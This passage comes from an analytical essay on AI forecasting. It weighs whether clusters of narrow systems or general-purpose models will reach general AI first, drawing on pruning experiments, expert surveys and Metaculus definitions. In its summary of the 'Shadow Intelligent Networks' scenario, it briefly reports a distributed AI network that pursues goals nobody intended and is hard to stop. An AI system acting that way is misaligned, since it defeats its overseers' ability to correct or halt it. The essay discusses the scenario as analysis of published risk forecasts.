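Kerry and Mishra conclude that the future of AI is a mosaic. Their examples include AlphaFold and GraphCast, which were specialised from the start, and versions of Meta's Llama that companies tune for a particular use. The Llama versions fit the description less well because they begin as general-purpose models.

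The specialist tools that stay in use tend to have unusual inputs, exact tests and enough users to justify their cost. Many jobs lack these features. Negotiating a lease or planning a school timetable takes language, common sense and much local detail, which suits a general model better. So specialist tools can remain the best at what they do without covering most human tasks.

### Skills that need broad training

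In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) ask whether developers can always train a strong narrow system without training a broad one first. Their main experiment used an artificial task about parity, which is whether a group of binary digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. The group 1011 contains three 1s, so its parity is odd.

Each network received a string of 64 digits and four switches. Each switch set the task of finding the parity of four particular digits, and the network had to learn which four. The narrow skill the researchers wanted was the combined task, with all four switches on, of finding the parity of all 16 digits together.

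Of 40 networks trained on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined one, 27 learned the combined task, typically within 200 million examples. None of the 40 other networks, which trained on the combined task alone, had learned it after two billion examples.

One likely reason is that there are about 635,000 ways to choose four digits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Once a network has learned the four small groups, it only needs to combine four answers. Michaud and colleagues think their networks did this, with the first layer finding the four parities and the second combining them. Networks with two hidden layers learned faster and somewhat more reliably than those with one, which fits that explanation.

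This is evidence that a narrow skill can depend on broader training, but only in a limited sense, because the extra tasks were the exact steps of the hard one. The experiment is closer to teaching a child to add before teaching long multiplication than to teaching an unrelated subject. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a huge collection of text.

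A cluster could also solve this puzzle. Engineers could train four small networks, one for each group of digits, and connect them to a fifth that combines their answers. They would have to know in advance that the task splits into those four parts, which the researchers knew because they had designed the task. Nobody has a full list of the parts of essay-writing or medical diagnosis, but training on broad data can cover many of them without such a list.

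### Narrow models cut from general ones

Michaud and colleagues also tried to make narrow networks from broad ones by pruning, which means removing parts of a network and then training what is left. They compared this with training a small network from scratch and with distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one.

The first test was to recognise even digits in handwriting with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning a larger network needed less data than either alternative to produce a network of a given size. It could also produce smaller networks, since the other methods could not consistently reach 97% with fewer than 25 neurons in the hidden layers.

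The second test was predicting Python code. The researchers started with a Llama model of about a billion parameters, removed some of its neurons and other parts, and trained it further on Python. The resulting model again did much better than the alternatives for a given size and amount of data. The comparison leaves out the training that went into Llama itself. That is reasonable for a developer, who can download Llama for free, but not for a forecast about which kind of system has to come first.

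The results do not mean that a general model contains a separate Python component that can be extracted. After some further training, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least important for Python. Skills were often tangled together in the parity networks, so when the researchers pruned a network to keep one skill, they could often recover some of another that they had meant to remove. A penalty that pushed the network to switch off whole neurons largely solved this in the small parity networks. But the researchers did not check what else their pruned Python models could still do, so those models, though smaller and good at Python, may not have been narrow.

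If the best narrow systems are built from general-purpose models, clusters would mainly make those models' abilities cheaper to use, as in the proposals for societies of small language models. Such clusters could still appear before full general AI, but they would not have made AI broad, because the models developers started from would already be broad.

Researchers have not settled how a general model's intelligence is structured. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a general model may be a large collection of separate skills, in which case developers should be able to extract strong specialists and perhaps recombine them. But if its intelligence comes from one unified procedure that it applies to everything, a specialist as good as the general model would need that whole procedure, and developers could remove very little.

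## How surveys and forecasting questions count combined systems

Whether clusters or general-purpose models reach general AI first depends partly on how general AI is defined, and forecasters define it differently. A large enough collection of narrow systems would count as human-level AI in some well-known forecasts, but others exclude such a collection by definition, however much it could do.

### A survey that accepts any number of machines

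The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the October 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. One question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would become feasible, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition leaves aside tasks such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

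The definition uses the plural "machines", so it allows one machine to do the accounts and another to drive the lorry. When AI Impacts (2014) discussed what people might mean by "human-level AI", it considered running costs, how closely a machine must match human work and how much of that work it must cover, but not whether one machine has to do everything.

The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The answers depended heavily on how the researchers framed the question. Respondents asked to name a year for each probability expected a 50% chance in about 17 years, while those asked to give a probability for each year expected it in about 34. The group ran another survey in 2024, but its results were still to come as of October 2025, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a post about its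 methods.

Other respondents predicted when machines could fully take over every occupation, again doing the work better and more cheaply than people. They gave even odds of this by 2116, 69 years later than for every task. Grace and colleagues found the gap surprising, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, and they do not know what caused it. They note that only the task question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that the occupation question came after several about particular jobs, such as surgeon.

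Another possibility is that people expect machines to do every task in a job separately long before any system can combine them to do the whole job. That would be the difference between a toolbox and a cluster, and it is why Brundage's robot waiter has to carry plates and talk at the same time. But the survey did not test this explanation, so the gap is not evidence about how hard integration is.

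### A question that requires one unified system

Metaculus is a website that combines people's forecasts of future events. Its best-known question on the subject is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). A system has to pass several tests, including the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and sentences in which only common sense reveals what a pronoun refers to. It also has to learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

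A single "unified" system must pass all the tests, not a collection of specialised programs, one for each kind of test, that somebody has "cobbled together". For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress in the game. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a stricter Metaculus question that also involves assembling a model, sets the same condition.

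Between autumn 2025 and mid-2026, the median Metaculus date for weakly general AI barely changed, moving from October 2027 to 3 September 2027. The median for the stricter version moved more than two and a half years earlier, from June 2033 to 8 November 2030.

At least one trader in the play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it, citing the need for a unified system and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

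### A depot of specialists

Suppose workers do 20,000 different tasks in total, and engineers build a separate machine for each. Every machine does its task better and more cheaply than any person but can do nothing else. The machines are all in one depot, where a simple program looks up each incoming job in a table and starts the right machine.

The depot meets the AI Impacts definition, taken literally, because its machines can do every task without human help. It does not even have to be a cluster, since the machines never pass work to one another. It is a set of separate tools with a dispatcher, so it could meet the survey's definition even if the first premise of the cluster forecast, that combining systems adds ability, were false.

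The depot does not meet the criteria of the Metaculus question. One machine gets full marks in the exam but cannot explain its answers, and another explores all 24 rooms of the game but cannot report where it is. The engineers could add a program that turns each machine's records into sentences, and the depot would then pass both of these tests. But the depot would still be a set of specialised sub-systems cobbled together, and the question excludes such systems regardless of what they can do.

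Conversely, a single model might pass every Metaculus test yet be unable to install the wiring in a house, one of the tasks in the AI Impacts survey. Neither milestone implies the other, so the 20-year gap between their central dates does not simply reflect disagreement about the speed of progress.

The depot may not meet even the survey's definition with narrow machines alone. Some people's work is dealing with problems nobody expected, such as the outbreak that no service covered. If "every task" includes that work, one of the 20,000 machines has to be able to handle almost any problem, so it can't be narrow.

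The Metaculus condition is also hard to apply to a language model that hands *Montezuma's Revenge* to a specialised game player. The model could explain its exam answers and describe the game as it went along, but the combination might count as either a unified system with a tool or two separate systems joined together. The question can be settled by a demonstration, a credible statement from the developers or a majority vote of a special committee, so people might have to decide case by case.

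### Experts rate an "AI ecology"

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to asking about clusters directly. The three worked at the US National Intelligence University and wanted to map possible futures rather than predict one. They divided the subject into 14 dimensions, such as how capable AI becomes, how fast the change is and who makes the breakthrough. They counted 47 conditions within these dimensions, although their results table lists 46. They received 79 sets of ratings for how likely each condition was and 42 for how much it would affect society and security.

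One of the four conditions for capability was an "AI ecology", in which interacting systems and agents develop together until they match or exceed people in several domains. Kilian and colleagues describe it as a variation on Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Respondents gave it the highest likelihood of the four and the lowest impact:

| Condition | Description | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
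| Low | little better than the systems of the time | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Moderate | increasingly powerful across many cognitive tasks | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| AI ecology | many interacting systems that become highly capable | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| AGI | one system as general as a person, able to improve itself | 0.51 | 0.74 |

Experts' average scores on a likelihood rating scale were 66% for a group of systems and 51% for AGI. These scores are not probabilities of competing outcomes, which could not add up to more than 1, whereas the scores for the four conditions add up to 2.06. Some participants objected that the conditions overlapped, and the researchers told participants to rate each one independently. The scores also don't show which condition experts expected first, because someone who expected an AI ecology to lead to AGI could rate both highly.

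The impact scores are odd because respondents expected an AI ecology to affect society and security less than AI that hardly improved, even though an AI ecology could by definition become superhuman. Perhaps they thought that many systems would limit one another, or imagined a much weaker network than the one defined.

Kilian and colleagues approached AI companies, universities and risk analysts, including some in defence and intelligence, and also recruited through online forums and conferences on existential risk. Participants rated their own expertise, and those with only basic knowledge gave answers that varied much more. There were fewer impact ratings because many experts were uncomfortable with such speculative questions. The survey also predates GPT-4 and the agents that now work in large teams, so participants answered before they had seen general-purpose models do most of this work.

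### Intelligence from a network of machines

Kilian and colleagues used the ratings to develop four scenarios. The third, "Shadow Intelligent Networks", draws on Drexler's services and on plans for smart electricity grids and new communications networks. In this scenario, researchers discover that machines can become more general by communicating with one another. Large Western technology companies lead the work, capability spreads across a wide network, and advanced AI arrives between about 2042 and 2062. The main danger is that the network pursues goals nobody intended and is hard to stop because it is so spread out.

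The scenario is closer to the super-cluster idea than most published forecasts are, because generality comes from the connections between agents. It does not explain how the network would produce that generality. It also describes the agents as having low capability, which is hard to reconcile with the definition of an AI ecology.

To create the scenarios, the researchers paired the conditions, averaged the scores in each pair and had a program sort 1,120 pairs into four groups with similar scores. For example, AGI had a likelihood score of 0.51 and a competitive race to build it had 0.55, so the pair got 0.53. If these were probabilities, the chance of both happening could not be higher than 0.51. Two conditions can also have similar scores without tending to occur together. No respondent was asked how likely the whole scenario was, so it is best read as a story the researchers wrote around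 a group of ratings.

The study's appendix also defines "narrow AI systems convergence", in which many separate AI tools spread, grow more powerful and combine into one superintelligence, "like strands of DNA". This is the study's closest match to the forecast that narrow systems will merge into something greater. It goes further than the cluster forecast by ending in superintelligence, and it has no intermediate stage of clusters. The results table has no rating for it, so we can't tell from the study how plausible the experts found it.

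### Three ways, and a fourth

Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024) give combined systems a more prominent place in *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways*, from the US think tank Special Competitive Studies Project. They describe three trends: language models get bigger and better; separate AI functions such as planning, memory and sensing improve and combine; and the underlying technology, from chips to energy, advances. They expect these trends to merge into a "fourth way".

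Combining systems comes up mainly in the second trend. Maykish and colleagues ask readers to imagine today's AI with better reasoning, planning, creativity and memory, plus the ability to coordinate more than 700 specialised GPT models. They say the result would be "something much more general". They call this a thought experiment, and they do not explain how breadth would become an ability to handle tasks outside the components' range. The cluster forecast's third premise has the same gap.

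The paper also suggests that if language models stopped improving, they would still be useful as the interface between people and "systems-of-systems". This describes HuggingGPT reasonably well, and in such a system everything else connects to a general-purpose model. Many of the specialists would also start out general, because the paper describes specialisation as tuning a large trained model for one purpose.

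The paper sets out four stages: today's AI, an intermediate "more-general" stage, AGI and superintelligence. Like the cluster forecast, it places a stage between today's AI and AGI, but it defines that stage only as more general, so a single improved model would fit it as well as a super-cluster would.

Maykish and colleagues list step-by-step reasoning in the second trend, as one of the functions that would be combined with language models. By the time they revised the paper in November 2024, OpenAI had released o1, a language model that did such reasoning itself, and they put o1 in the first trend. A function that might have been a separate component had become part of the general model within months, which is a small sign that the first trend was the one happening.

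### Milestones in recent forecasts

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, describes enormous teams of AI workers that are copies of one general-purpose model. In the scenario, progress comes mainly from these copies taking over AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, keeps that picture in its forecast.

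Their first milestone is a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The second is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. They give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

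Both milestones concern what AI can do rather than how it is built, so a super-cluster that could replace a company's researchers would probably count. However, neither milestone is a stage of joined specialists. The methods behind the dates extrapolate such things as AI's judgement about which research to pursue, the share of research work that Anthropic has automated and how much AI is speeding up progress, but none measures how well separate narrow systems combine.

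The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree such a system existed before 2100, and expected this to happen in 2050 if it did.

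The definition leaves open whether "a system" can consist of many narrow ones. The panel might accept a software version of the depot if one company sold it as a single subscription. The same programs from 20,000 separate suppliers would be harder to call one system.

Some forecasts do not define AGI. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 Forecast Be Graded?"), Lee (2026) looks at the nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026* by the investor Nathan Benaich. The last is simply "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions each year, and of the previous ten he judged two correct, five partly correct and three wrong. Lee objects that nobody can grade this one properly without knowing what would count as AGI.

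| Forecast | Would joined narrow systems count? | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues) | yes, and they need not be joined | 50% by 2047 |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | no, if they are only specialised sub-systems | September 2027 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | unclear, possibly if sold as one system | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
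| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks (Lifland and colleagues) | probably | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| "AGI 2027" (Lee) | no definition | 2027 |

None of these forecasts has a separate stage for clusters. This is only weak evidence against such a stage, because forecasters mostly answer the questions they are given, and these questions are about the end point. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey with the same emphasis. Half of the survey was about scores on five benchmarks related to AI research, which measure how capable a system is but don't show whether it is a cluster.

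### Signs of a cluster stage

Suppose a research group collects 200 unfamiliar jobs, each of which needs skills from at least two fields. It tries three arrangements: narrow components with a narrow coordinator, a general-purpose model alone, and the general-purpose model with all the narrow components as tools. These invented results show how many jobs each might complete:

| Arrangement | During a cluster stage | If general models provide the breadth |
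|---|---|---|
| Narrow components and narrow coordinator | 120 | 20 |
| General-purpose model alone | 60 | 110 |
| General-purpose model with narrow components | 140 | 140 |

The bottom row is the same in both cases and shows the kind of result a developer is most likely to advertise. Telling the cases apart requires removing the general-purpose model and seeing how much ability is left.

The timing of improvements would be another sign of whether progress comes from clusters or from general models. In a cluster stage, a system should become able to do new kinds of tasks when engineers add connections, even if the components stay the same. If general models are responsible, many unrelated abilities should improve at once whenever a developer replaces the model, even without new connections.

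The work needed to add a field matters especially for super-clusters. If the third, fifth and tenth fields each took less work to add than the one before, the system would be benefiting from its size. Hearsay-II and Watson needed mostly new components for new subjects, so a steady fall in that work would be a change from those systems. Engineers would have to count the work of collecting data and building tests as well as writing connectors.

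The history of the components also needs checking. A medical program that began as a copy of Llama may do only one job, but it could not have been built without a general-purpose model. It would be strong evidence for the forecast if components trained for one field from the start did a rising share of the work, with neither a person nor a general-purpose model passing the work between them.

The number of agents in use, the number of tools connected through MCP and sales of specialised AI products would be poor guides, because all three could rise quickly in either case.

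A forecasting question based on these signs could be when a system with no general-purpose model, either as a component or as the coordinator, will first complete half of a hidden set of jobs that each span two fields. The rules would have to specify whether a component trained by a general model is allowed. Judges would need to inspect the components, because scores alone can't show which kind of system produced them.
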